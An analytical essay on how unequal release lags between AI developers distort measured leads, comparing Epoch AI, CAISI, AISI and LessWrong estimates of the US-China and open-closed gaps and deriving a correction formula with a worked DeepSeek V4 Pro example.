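# How unequal release lags distort measured leads between AI developers

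## What a lead between AI developers is and why release dates stand in for it

A few companies train the large, general-purpose AI models that write text and code, solve mathematical problems and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the leading US developers, and their Chinese rivals include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. These companies release new models every few months, each usually stronger than the last, so people who follow the field tend to measure the gap between two developers in time. One developer is eight months ahead of another if the second has just reached a level of ability that the first reached eight months ago.

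When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, the model performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier. CAISI therefore placed DeepSeek about eight months behind the frontier, meaning the most capable models of the day. *How far behind are open models*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses the same kind of comparison. It finds that on tests whose questions are not public, the best freely downloadable models perform roughly like the best proprietary models of eight to ten months earlier. Neither figure predicts how long a follower will take to catch up, which may be more or less than the measured lag.

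CAISI's comparison uses the dates when OpenAI released GPT-5 and DeepSeek released V4, rather than the dates when the companies finished those models, which developers seldom publish. Release dates are a good choice because they are public, exact to the day, and available for any model that outsiders can buy or download. But most people who hear "eight months ahead" take it as a claim about when each company became able to build something, and a company can finish a model long before releasing it.

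### Who wants the number

Governments treat the lead as a measure of national strength. When the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, announced an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025, it quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". Lutnick also called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. Companies also press governments to protect the lead. An Anthropic essay on how the US-Chinese competition might stand in 2028, for example, urges democracies not to squander their advantage or make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

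The lead matters to investors because it affects what developers can charge. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that two Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks that lifted Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. If customers can get nearly the same work done elsewhere for less, the leader has to cut its prices or lose those customers. Lv (2026) gives an example in *China's AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals*. In August 2026, the official version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro and the American model Grok 4.6 came out on the same day. Both ranked in the top tier on independent tests, but V4 Pro cost less than a seventh as much as Grok 4.6.

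Safety researchers pay most attention to the lag of downloadable models. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can filter out dangerous requests, but anyone who downloads a model can switch such filters off. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts the lag at only several months. Defenders have roughly that long between a dangerous ability first appearing behind safeguards and becoming available without them. In cybersecurity, the interval was six to seven months in October 2026, according to *Open-weight models*, a collection of estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI.

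The lead also matters in the debate about slowing AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a warning from Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, that the fear of falling behind could drive governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. A country that believes it is a year ahead has less reason to fear a pause than one that believes it is three weeks ahead, so an error in the estimate could move policy toward or away from a pause.

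### From training to release

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes model development as a series of stages that often overlap. In pretraining, the developer trains the model on enormous amounts of text and other data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, the developer refines the base model by training it on selected examples, rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. The developer typically alternates between further training and testing until the results are satisfactory.

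Much of the recent gain in models' ability has come from post-training, so a model is usually not at full strength when pretraining ends. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, according to Buck's post *How useful is the information you get* on the blog of the safety group Redwood Research. OpenAI spent some of those months improving the model, so they should not all be counted as waiting.

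Internal use often begins while this work is still going on. Staff use the model, sometimes in an early version, to write code or run experiments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the company's test findings, is dated 7 April, but staff had been using an early version of the model since 24 February. In safety evaluation, the developer checks whether the model behaves as intended and whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack, for example. Government testers may take part at this point. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) notes that CAISI evaluates some companies' models for national security risks before release.

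A developer may then give access only to selected partners, which is a restricted release, or to any customer, which is general availability. It can also do both at once. Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for a small number of trusted partners. Some developers also publish the model's weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training that hold most of what the model has learned. Anyone with enough hardware can then run a copy.

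| Event | Do outsiders normally see the date? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining ends | No, though it sometimes comes out later |
| Post-training ends | No |
| Internal use begins | Rarely, and then usually after the fact |
| Safety evaluation starts and ends | Rarely; results tend to appear at release |
| Restricted release | Usually, if the developer announces it |
| General availability | Yes |
| Publication of weights | Yes |

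Outsiders thus see the end of the process fairly well but almost nothing of the middle. Bengio and colleagues say that public knowledge of internally deployed systems is especially limited. Regulators may learn somewhat more, because new rules in California, New York and the European Union require companies to give them periodic reports that the public does not see. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) sets out what companies could include in these reports.

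Even public release dates need care. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as an online service on 17 July 2026, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, and published the weights on 27 July, according to Lv's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (2026). Either date could go into a chart as the release date. A single name can also cover two different models. On the coding test DeepSWE, the preview version of DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 12.8 and the official version of August 2026 scored 62.7, so anyone who pairs the preview's date with the official version's score will make DeepSeek look months faster than it was. The term "deployment" is ambiguous too. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, warns that it can often cover more than public release, including use inside the company.

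### Open-weight and closed models

Many published leads compare groups of developers, most often grouped by how people can access their models. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. A closed model stays on servers that its developer controls, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface (API). "Open-source" is a stricter term than "open-weight" and usually means the developer has also disclosed the training data, code and training process.

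*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, observes that most Chinese developers publish their models' weights. The leading American companies keep the weights of their strongest models private. This gives some basis for the common habit of treating "open" and "Chinese" models as the same, but some of the most important models on both sides are exceptions.

Alibaba is the clearest Chinese case. From January 2025 it offered its top models, the Max line, only through its own services and released weights only for smaller models, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. It changed course in August 2026 and published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max. The previous flagship, Qwen3.7-Max, had closed weights and ranked first among language models built in China, as *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* reported. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, has published the weights of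 many models but kept GLM-5-Turbo closed. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* attributes such decisions to the need to make money. Baidu has moved from a closed strategy to publishing the weights of some flagships, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*.

In the United States, OpenAI has published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and Google has published those of its Gemma models, but both companies reserve their most capable systems for their own services. Meta offers Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model for agents that run on a user's own machine.

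The choice of grouping changes which models are compared. When Qwen3.7-Max was the best Chinese model, an estimate of the American lead over China had to include it, but an estimate of the closed models' lead over open ones had to use a weaker, open model instead. CAISI's estimate of eight months compares American with Chinese models, while Epoch AI found in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months. The two organisations also used different tests, so their figures are not conflicting estimates of the same quantity.

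### True lead, measured lead and holding period

The leader is the developer, or group of developers, that first reaches a given capability internally. The *true lead* is the time from then until the follower reaches the same capability internally. The *measured lead* is the time between the leader's and the follower's public releases of models with equal measured capability. Outsiders want to know the true lead but can usually calculate only the measured lead.

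The *holding period*, or release lag, written *h*, is the time between a model reaching its final capability inside the developer and its first public release. Testing a finished model counts toward this period, but if a safety test leads to more training that changes what the model can do, the period starts only after that training. Giving a few partners access does not end it. If a model is never released to the public, as Anthropic intended for Mythos Preview, the holding period never ends and there is no release date to compare.

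Holding periods create two frontiers at any moment. The *public frontier* is the best capability among released models. The *internal frontier* is the best among all existing models, released or not, so it can never be lower than the public one. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI released GPT-5 but held back another model that had performed at gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Delaney and Acharya used this case to argue that the public and policymakers were losing sight of the real frontier. They also thought the delay could serve as an "adaptation buffer", giving society time to prepare for new abilities before everyone has them.

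Opinions differ on how far apart the two frontiers usually are. Delaney and Acharya wrote in 2025 that the models behind the major chatbots spend months inside the company before release. Buck thinks competition has since made companies release models fairly quickly once training and evaluation are done. He guesses that knowing everything an employee of a leading AI company knows would be worth about as much to him as seeing 2.5 months into the future, but that knowledge includes safety methods and research ideas as well as unreleased models.

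Suppose two invented developers, Alder and Birch, finish equally good models on 1 March. Alder releases its model after 7 days, on 8 March, and Birch releases its model after 122 days, on 1 July. An outsider who tests both models finds that Birch has only just matched what Alder offered on 8 March, and reports that Birch is 115 days behind. The true lead is zero, and the measured lead comes entirely from the difference in how long the developers held their models.

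More careful testing would not help, because the two models are equal and the test scores are right. The chart also omits the fact that Birch's engineers had a model as good as Alder's all spring and could have been using it to build the next one.

Birch may have spent the four months on safety testing or on building the product around the model. It may have lacked the computing capacity to serve customers, waited for a better commercial moment, or wanted to keep the model's abilities secret from rivals. An outsider who has only the two release dates and the scores cannot tell whether Birch held the model back for one of these reasons or finished its research four months later.

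## How benchmark-based leads are calculated

To calculate a lead from release dates, a researcher has to decide when two models count as equally capable. Researchers do this in several quite different ways.

Benchmark-based leads are calculated from models' scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix faults in real software. A single benchmark is useful only for a while. At first every model scores near zero, and later every good model scores near 100%, so the scores no longer show which model is ahead in either case. Different models also tend to be tested on different benchmarks.

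### One scale for many tests

Epoch AI deals with both difficulties by combining many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. Each model m has a capability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α, which describes how sharply scores rise as models improve. The expected score is

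score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. If a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, then σ(0) = 0.5 and the model should get half marks. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that come closest to reproducing all the known scores at once. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and Epoch AI has since raised the number of benchmarks to 41. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, provided that other models link their tests together.

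The numbers on the scale are arbitrary. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and only the differences between scores are meaningful. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score, so models that few people have tested are left out of the estimate, however good they are. In October 2025, Epoch AI could not yet score some new open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b, and warned that the gap at the time probably looked larger than it was.

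Epoch AI fits all the scores together, so new data can change old results. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.35 in the data behind Epoch's May 2026 estimate and 161.71 in the data Epoch used in September. The difference equals about two months of progress at the recent pace.

The scale also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, which Ho and colleagues admit is untrue. Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicted. Several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better. A company that concentrates on a skill the benchmarks barely cover will look further behind than its customers think it is.

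### Counting back from each day

For its May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI calculated a gap for each day from 1 January to 28 May. For each day, it took the open-weight model with the highest ECI score among those released by then. It then looked back along the public frontier for the most recent date on which the best available model was not significantly better than this open one. The gap is the number of days since that date. The average of these daily gaps is the four months already mentioned.

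"Not significantly better" is a generous standard. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch repeatedly draws a new set of benchmark results at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and refits the scale to each new set. These redrawn sets are called bootstrap samples. If the open model scores higher than the older frontier model in at least 5% of the samples, Epoch treats it as having plausibly caught up. An open model can score lower in 94 samples out of 100 and still count as level. Epoch compares the two models within each sample because refitting can move many scores up or down together.

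Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, illustrates the rule's effect. It scores 151.0 in Epoch AI's September data. GPT-5 Pro had the highest score, 150.3, until Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.1, on 18 November 2025. By score alone, K2.6 was five months behind when it came out. But its uncertainty range overlaps with Gemini 3 Pro's, so K2.6 would probably count as having matched that model too. The gap would then be measured from 11 December, when OpenAI released the clearly stronger GPT-5.2 Pro, and would fall to 4.3 months.

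This calculation measures the gap from the release of the first closed model that the open model cannot match to the release of the open model itself. If Google had released Gemini 3 Pro two weeks later, K2.6's gap on plain scores would have been two weeks shorter, with no change in either model. After the open model's release, the gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so the average includes this wait.

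An earlier Epoch AI estimate, from October 2025, averaged the gap over levels of capability instead of days. Epoch plotted ECI against date for the open and closed frontiers and measured the horizontal distance between the two lines at each ECI level. The average was 3.5 months, which Epoch reported as three in its headline, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The later estimate of four months falls inside that interval, so the two estimates are only weak evidence that open models have fallen further behind.

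The gap also varied widely around that average. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, and Epoch counted it as level although it scored 125 to GPT-4's 126. In the summer of 2024 there was no gap, because Llama 3.1-405B, an open-weight model from Meta, rated on par with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

Epoch AI used a different rule to compare China with the United States, treating scores within one ECI point of each other as equal. By that rule, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. The maximum reflects GPT-4, which, according to Epoch AI, topped the index for roughly a year, while the next-longest stay at the top lasted a little over three months.

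Epoch describes the Chinese gap as similar to the gap between open and closed models, since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open. But the Chinese gap is seven months, twice the 3.5-month gap between open and closed models. The matching rule probably accounts for part of the difference. Llama probably accounts for some of the rest, because it closed the gap for open models in 2024 but, as an American model, did not narrow the Chinese gap.

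### Trend lines through released models

CAISI works from individual questions where Epoch works from whole benchmarks. Its method comes from item response theory, a branch of statistics for exams in which students answer questions of unequal difficulty. The models are the students. Model i has capability θ, question j has difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the question is

p_ij = σ(θ_i − δ_j)

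This is the one-parameter version, in which questions differ only in difficulty. Unlike the ECI, it has no slope parameter. A model has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals its capability, and a 73% chance if the question is one unit easier.

CAISI reports the results on a scale where every 200 points triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. So on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

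CAISI then plots each model at its public release date and fits one trend line through each country's frontier models. The chart uses 35 models and 16 benchmarks. The American line runs roughly eight months ahead of the Chinese one. Comparing V4 Pro directly with GPT-5 gives almost the same lead, since they were released 260 days apart.

A trend line smooths out individual releases, so a single model that comes out a few weeks late will barely move it. But if every frontier developer in one country held its models for an extra month before release, that country's line would shift a month to the right.

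### Matching pairs of models

The July 2026 paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only skills useful for cyberattacks and doesn't use a common scale. It pairs each open model with closed models that did about as well on the same tests, and the lag is the time between their releases.

AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, some of which a data analyst with little security knowledge could do, while others required ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, performed much like Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, two closed models released in February, which puts it four months behind. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

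The second kind of test was a set of simulated computer networks that the model had to break into without help. One of them, "The Last Ones", requires a chain of 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. V4 Pro did worse than even Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been at the cyber frontier.

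AISI's published lag of four to seven months is the spread between GLM-5.2's results on two kinds of test, and it includes no statistical margin. V4 Pro's lag on the simulated network was longer than seven months, but AISI treats simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has few of them. AISI also made no special effort to get the best results from the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Even so, the published lag was shorter than the six to ten months AISI had measured for open models released between January and September 2025.

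Matching pairs is easy to follow and doesn't rely on a statistical model. However, it requires judging what counts as "about as well", and it works only when the tester has access to a closed model of similar strength.

### Crossing score thresholds

The LessWrong essay that put open (downloadable) models eight to ten months behind closed ones analyzes 17 benchmarks separately. On most of them, it sets a threshold at every five percentage points. For each threshold, it measures the time from when the first closed model reaches it to when the first open model does.

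OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, was the first closed model to pass several benchmark thresholds. DeepSeek's R1, released on 20 January 2025, passed some of the same thresholds. Each benchmark with a shared threshold therefore gives a gap of 130 days, or 4.3 months. A pair of models counts only once per benchmark, however many thresholds they share. The full analysis produced about 110 gaps.

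Few benchmarks have results for every important model, so for each threshold someone had to judge whether an untested model would have passed it first. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of these judgements, and the human researchers overruled it in several cases. The method is also biased towards lucky results, because the first model to pass a threshold is often one that happened to score a little above its true level. Testers usually run more closed models than open ones, which gives the closed group more chances of a lucky score. The dates recorded for closed models therefore tend to be too early, which makes the measured gap between closed and open models too long.

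The figure of eight to ten months comes from the eight benchmarks whose questions are private. On the nine public ones, the best open models were only four to six months behind.

### Looking back and looking forward

The 4.3 months between o1-preview and R1 can measure the gap between their developers as of either release date. As of January 2025, it was the *backward-looking gap*, which is how long ago the leader had released a model as good as the follower's best. As of September 2024, it was the *forward-looking gap*, which is how long the follower would need to match the leader's newest model. Nobody could have known the forward-looking gap at the time.

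All the estimates above are backward-looking. Someone deciding how long defenders have to prepare needs to know how long the follower will take to match the leader's current models, which can be quite different if the leader has just made a large advance. AISI cautions that its own finding, that GLM-5.2 matched closed models from February 2026, gives little indication of how soon an open model will match the jump in cyber ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought in April.

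A forward-looking series built only from thresholds that open models have already reached makes followers look faster than they are. It includes a recent advance only if an open model matched it quickly, and it leaves out slower cases that are still unfinished. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an earlier post that used only WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, reports one such case. R1 did not catch up with OpenAI's first reasoning models on that benchmark, and no open model had done so eleven months after o1-preview. The LessWrong essay avoids the bias by assigning each gap to the date on which the open model closed it.

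### Turning points into months

| Estimate | Groups compared | What counts as a match | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2023 to October 2025 | Open and closed | No statistically significant difference | 3 |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Open and closed | Ahead in at least 5% of samples | 4 |
| The same, stricter rule | Open and closed | A higher ECI score | 6 |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | China and US | Within one ECI point | 7 (range 4 to 14) |
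| CAISI, April 2026 | China and US | Position on fitted trend lines | 8 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed, cyber only | Similar test results | 4 to 7 |
| LessWrong essay, 2026 | Open and closed | The same score threshold | 8 to 10 private, 4 to 6 public |

Much of the spread comes from the rules in the third column. Comparing the *time gap* with the *score gap* shows this most clearly. The time gap is a lead in months, and the score gap is the same lead in benchmark points on a single date. On a chart of the two frontiers, the time gap is the horizontal distance between them and the score gap is the vertical distance.

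For the first five months of 2026, Epoch AI found an average time gap of four months and an average score gap of 8 ECI points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points. These figures seem to disagree. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At that pace,

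8 points ÷ 14 points per year × 12 months per year ≈ 7 months

Using actual release dates gives an even longer time. Epoch compares the 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

The 5% rule explains most of the discrepancy. The frontier rises by less than five points in four months, so the rule in effect treats about three points of the open models' deficit as possible noise. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the time gap grew to six months.

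The remaining month probably arises because the frontier advances unevenly. It jumps when a company releases a record-breaking model and stays flat until the next one, whereas a rate of 14 points a year assumes steady progress. Epoch's trend line reached Kimi K2.6's score of 151.0 at the end of August 2025, more than seven and a half months before the model came out. The real frontier did not pass 151.0 until Gemini 3 Pro arrived in November, so K2.6 trailed it by only five months.

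This also explains much of the apparent conflict between Epoch's four months and CAISI's eight. In Epoch's September data, DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 149.2, just under GPT-5, so the two organisations agree on which American model it most resembles, even though they used different tests. CAISI in effect measures the lag from GPT-5's release. Under Epoch's 5% rule, V4 Pro's score would probably have counted as level with the frontier until Gemini 3 Pro came out, about five months before V4 Pro's release. Epoch's average also uses the best open model available on each day, which in late April was K2.6.

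Both conventions are reasonable, but they measure different things. CAISI's figure is close to the age of the nearest American equivalent, while Epoch's is the time since a model of that quality could still have counted as the best in the world. CAISI's figure is closer to the measured lead as defined earlier, because it is the time between the releases of two equal models.

The number of months that a point represents also changes. Models that did not reason at length improved by only 6 points a year, and at that pace 8 points would be worth 16 months. When progress sped up, a follower's lag in months would have fallen by more than half even if it always stayed 8 points behind.

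The time gaps between the leading companies are short by any of these rules. Ho and colleagues found in late 2025 that the ten strongest models lay within about 0.2 units of one another on their original, unstretched scale, and that the frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year. At that rate, the whole spread was equal to a little over four months of progress. A two-month error is tolerable in an estimate for China, but it would be about half of this spread.

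### How large the testing errors are

The choice of tests can matter more than the choice of rule. In DeepSeek's own evaluations, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI put it eight months behind. Both evaluated the same model, so the six-month difference comes from the tests and how each side ran them. A faulty installation is unlikely to explain the difference, because CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond.

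CAISI's individual results help explain the eight-month gap. Of the nine benchmarks it reported for V4 Pro, five were in mathematics and science, and on these V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 or came within a point of it. V4 Pro was five points behind on SWE-bench Verified and 14 to 17 points behind on the other three: a cybersecurity test, the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, and PortBench, which requires rewriting software in another programming language. CAISI gives equal weight to each of five subjects, and cybersecurity and abstract reasoning have only one benchmark each among these nine. If the same weighting is applied to the nine, those three tests carry half the total weight.

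Two of those three, PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 questions, are not public, so outsiders cannot check whether the questions are fair or whether some detail of the set-up favours American models. CAISI, an agency of a government that would like American models to lead, wrote PortBench itself and had not yet published a full description of it when the results came out. However, CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks beforehand, so it could not have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did worst.

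CAISI has a good reason to keep questions private, because developers can train their models on material that closely resembles a public test, which raises the score more than the underlying ability. Interconnects AI argues that Chinese developers can currently keep up on any public index for which they can build a matching training environment, which is a set of automatically marked practice tasks. Epoch AI also sees some evidence that open-weight developers optimise for benchmarks more aggressively than closed ones. If so, its index understates the gap.

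In the LessWrong results, the lag was about four months longer on private benchmarks than on public ones, which suggests the size of this error. Tuning may not explain the whole difference, because the private and public groups cover different subjects, and all three benchmarks classed as reasoning are private.

Poor hosting has the opposite effect. Many companies sell access to the same open-weight model, and some run it badly. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports an Epoch AI comparison of GLM-4.6 across 15 hosts. On GPQA Diamond, the model scored around 80% with the best hosts and below 40% with the worst. Some hosts cut answers short or passed on the wrong settings. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* calls such faults the biggest source of evaluation errors and says they particularly affect newer models.

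Hosting faults make an open model look weaker and its lag look longer. They are most likely on private benchmarks, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often avoid the developer's own service and use an outside host that promises not to store them. Bad hosting may therefore explain part of the difference between private and public results. CAISI reduced this risk by renting chips and running V4 Pro on them.

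A difference in holding periods can produce an error of the same order. The two invented developers, Alder and Birch, had a measured gap of 115 days when they were actually level. That error is nearly as large as the difference between public and private benchmarks. New questions or a better host can reduce the other errors, but not this one.

Epoch AI acknowledges the problem in the limitations of its estimate for 2026, writing that "leading closed labs do not always release their most capable models", for safety, commercial and competitive reasons. For example, its data list Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased, with no ECI score. Because of such unreleased models, Epoch expects its four-month figure to understate the true gap, though it does not estimate by how much. It mentions only closed developers, but open-weight developers may also hold finished models for a time,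 and each day of delay makes them look further behind.

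## How a difference in holding periods shifts the measured lead

The size of this error follows from the definitions of the two leads. Call the leader A and the follower B, and choose one level of capability, c. A reaches c internally on the date T_A(c), holds its model for a period h_A(c), and therefore releases it on T_A(c) + h_A(c). B reaches the same level on T_B(c), holds its model for h_B(c) and releases it on T_B(c) + h_B(c). The measured lead is B's release date minus A's:

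measured lead = [T_B(c) + h_B(c)] − [T_A(c) + h_A(c)]

Putting the capability dates together and the holding periods together gives

measured lead = [T_B(c) − T_A(c)] + [h_B(c) − h_A(c)]

Since T_B(c) − T_A(c) is the true lead,

true lead = measured lead + h_A(c) − h_B(c)

The corrected lead is the published lead plus the time the leader held its model before release, minus the time the follower held its own. For the two invented developers, Alder and Birch, the corrected lead is 115 + 7 − 122 = 0 days.

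This arithmetic holds for any two developers as long as the models being compared are equally capable. If the tests pair the wrong models, that adds a separate error. The error from release lags depends only on the difference between the holding periods. A leader that waits seven months and a follower that waits eight produce the same one-month error as a leader that releases at once and a follower that waits a month.

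Knowing just one holding period is enough to bound the true lead on one side, because the other period cannot be less than zero. The true lead is at most the measured lead plus the leader's holding period, and at least the measured lead minus the follower's. For example, if the leader held its model for two months and the measured lead is eight months, the true lead is at most ten months, however long the follower held its model.

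### The direction of the error

Suppose Alder always finishes its model on 1 January, and only the other dates vary.

| Case | Alder releases | Birch finishes | Birch releases | True lead | Measured lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder holds longer | 1 May | 1 July | 1 August | 6 months | 3 months |
| Birch holds longer | 1 February | 1 July | 1 November | 6 months | 9 months |
| Alder holds much longer | 1 July | 1 March | 1 April | 2 months | −3 months |

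Slow release makes a leader look less far ahead than it is and a follower look further behind. The apparent order reverses when the leader's extra holding time exceeds its true lead. In the last row, Alder was two months ahead but held its model five months longer than Birch did. An outsider would call Birch the leader and say that Alder took three months to catch up.

Interconnects' *5 Thoughts on Kimi K2 Thinking* described this effect in November 2025. It argued that Chinese developers release their models much faster than American developers do, which makes them look better when progress is rapid. It guessed that Anthropic was the slowest, sometimes taking months, with OpenAI somewhere in the middle. Moonshot's new open-weight model had just beaten the leading closed models on some benchmarks, and many people thought open models had never been closer to the frontier. The post put the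 gap in raw performance at four to six months or more, counting models the public could not use. These were one observer's impressions, and the post gave no dates for any particular model.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already avoided the problem in January 2025 by comparing training dates in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He wrote that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier, while DeepSeek had trained V3 in November and December. On that basis, DeepSeek had come close to American models that were seven to ten months older. Release dates give a shorter lead of about six months, from the first version of Sonnet in June 2024 to V3 on 26 December.

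If both sets of dates are right, Anthropic took one to four months longer than DeepSeek to get from training to release. Some of that time may have gone into post-training, since Amodei does not say which stages "training" covers. The models were also not an exact match. Amodei said that Sonnet was still notably ahead on many tests, though he had an interest in saying so.

### Which model's holding period counts

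Both holding periods in the formula are for models of the same capability, which the two developers usually finished at different times. When a follower releases a model today, the formula uses the leader's holding period for the older model that the follower has just matched. The holding period of the leader's newest model doesn't affect the measured lead until the follower releases a model that matches it.

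In July 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimated that Moonshot's Kimi K3 fell between OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro on the ECI scale. OpenAI had released those models 5.3 and 4.4 months before K3. The essay adds that more thorough safety testing in the United States could add another month, which means that h_A − h_B is one month in the formula. That extra month depends on how long OpenAI held these two models before releasing them in February and March. It is easy to use the holding period of a still-unreleased model by mistake, because such models attract attention.

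The essay also suggests that K3 seemed to catch up because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back much stronger models, presumably including GPT-6. Releasing GPT-6 that July would have widened the score gap, and few people would then have talked about China catching up. But K3 would still have matched models about five months old, so the backward-looking gap would have stayed the same.

The same qualification applies to Epoch AI's warning that unreleased closed models may make its estimate of the gap too small. An unreleased model that beats every released one widens the true score gap as soon as it exists, but it widens the backward-looking time gap only if it passed the follower's level before the released model that Epoch counts from did.

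The leader's newest model does matter for the forward-looking gap, because c is then that model's level. By extending the trend in Chinese releases, scaling01 projected that a Chinese model would match Claude Mythos Preview, which has an estimated ECI score of 161, by 7 March 2027. That is 11 months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. But only selected partners could use it in April. The public got nearly the same ability in early June with Claude Fable 5, which scored 160. Counting from that release shortens the projected lead to about nine months.

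Counting from the start of internal use in February would lengthen the lead to more than 12 months. The essay decided against this, partly because the early version may not have been the same model and partly because nobody outside the companies knows the equivalent dates for other models. There is another good reason not to do it. The projected Chinese date is a release date, and subtracting the leader's internal date from the follower's release date gives

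[T_B(c) + h_B(c)] − T_A(c) = true lead + h_B(c)

Correcting only the leader's date makes the measured lead too long by the follower's whole holding period. This error can be larger than the error from correcting neither date. For example, if both developers hold their models for three months, the uncorrected lead is accurate, but correcting only the leader's date makes it three months too long.

### A correction for DeepSeek V4 Pro

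For example, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro matched GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026, so OpenAI's measured lead is about 8.5 months.

We assume that OpenAI held GPT-5 for one to four months after it reached its final capability, and that DeepSeek held V4 Pro for up to two months. We chose these ranges to show the arithmetic, and neither company has published the dates needed to confirm them. The ranges reflect the common view that Chinese developers release sooner. DeepSeek also called the April version a preview, which may mean that it did not wait long. The table shows the true lead in months for several combinations of holding periods.

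| | DeepSeek held V4 Pro for 0 months | 1 month | 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI held GPT-5 for 1 month | 9.5 | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| 2.5 months | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| 4 months | 12.5 | 11.5 | 10.5 |

Under these assumptions, the true lead is between 7.5 and 12.5 months, with a midpoint of 10. The measured lead of 8.5 months is near the bottom of this range because OpenAI has the longer holding period in most of the assumed cases. If every combination of holding periods within the assumed ranges is equally likely, the chance that the true lead is shorter than 8.5 months is one in twelve.

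OpenAI's holding period contributes three of the five months of uncertainty, and DeepSeek's contributes two. If OpenAI published the date it finished GPT-5, the range would shrink to two months, while the equivalent date from DeepSeek would shrink it only to three. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's 2025 completion date is therefore the most useful missing fact for estimating China's position in April 2026.

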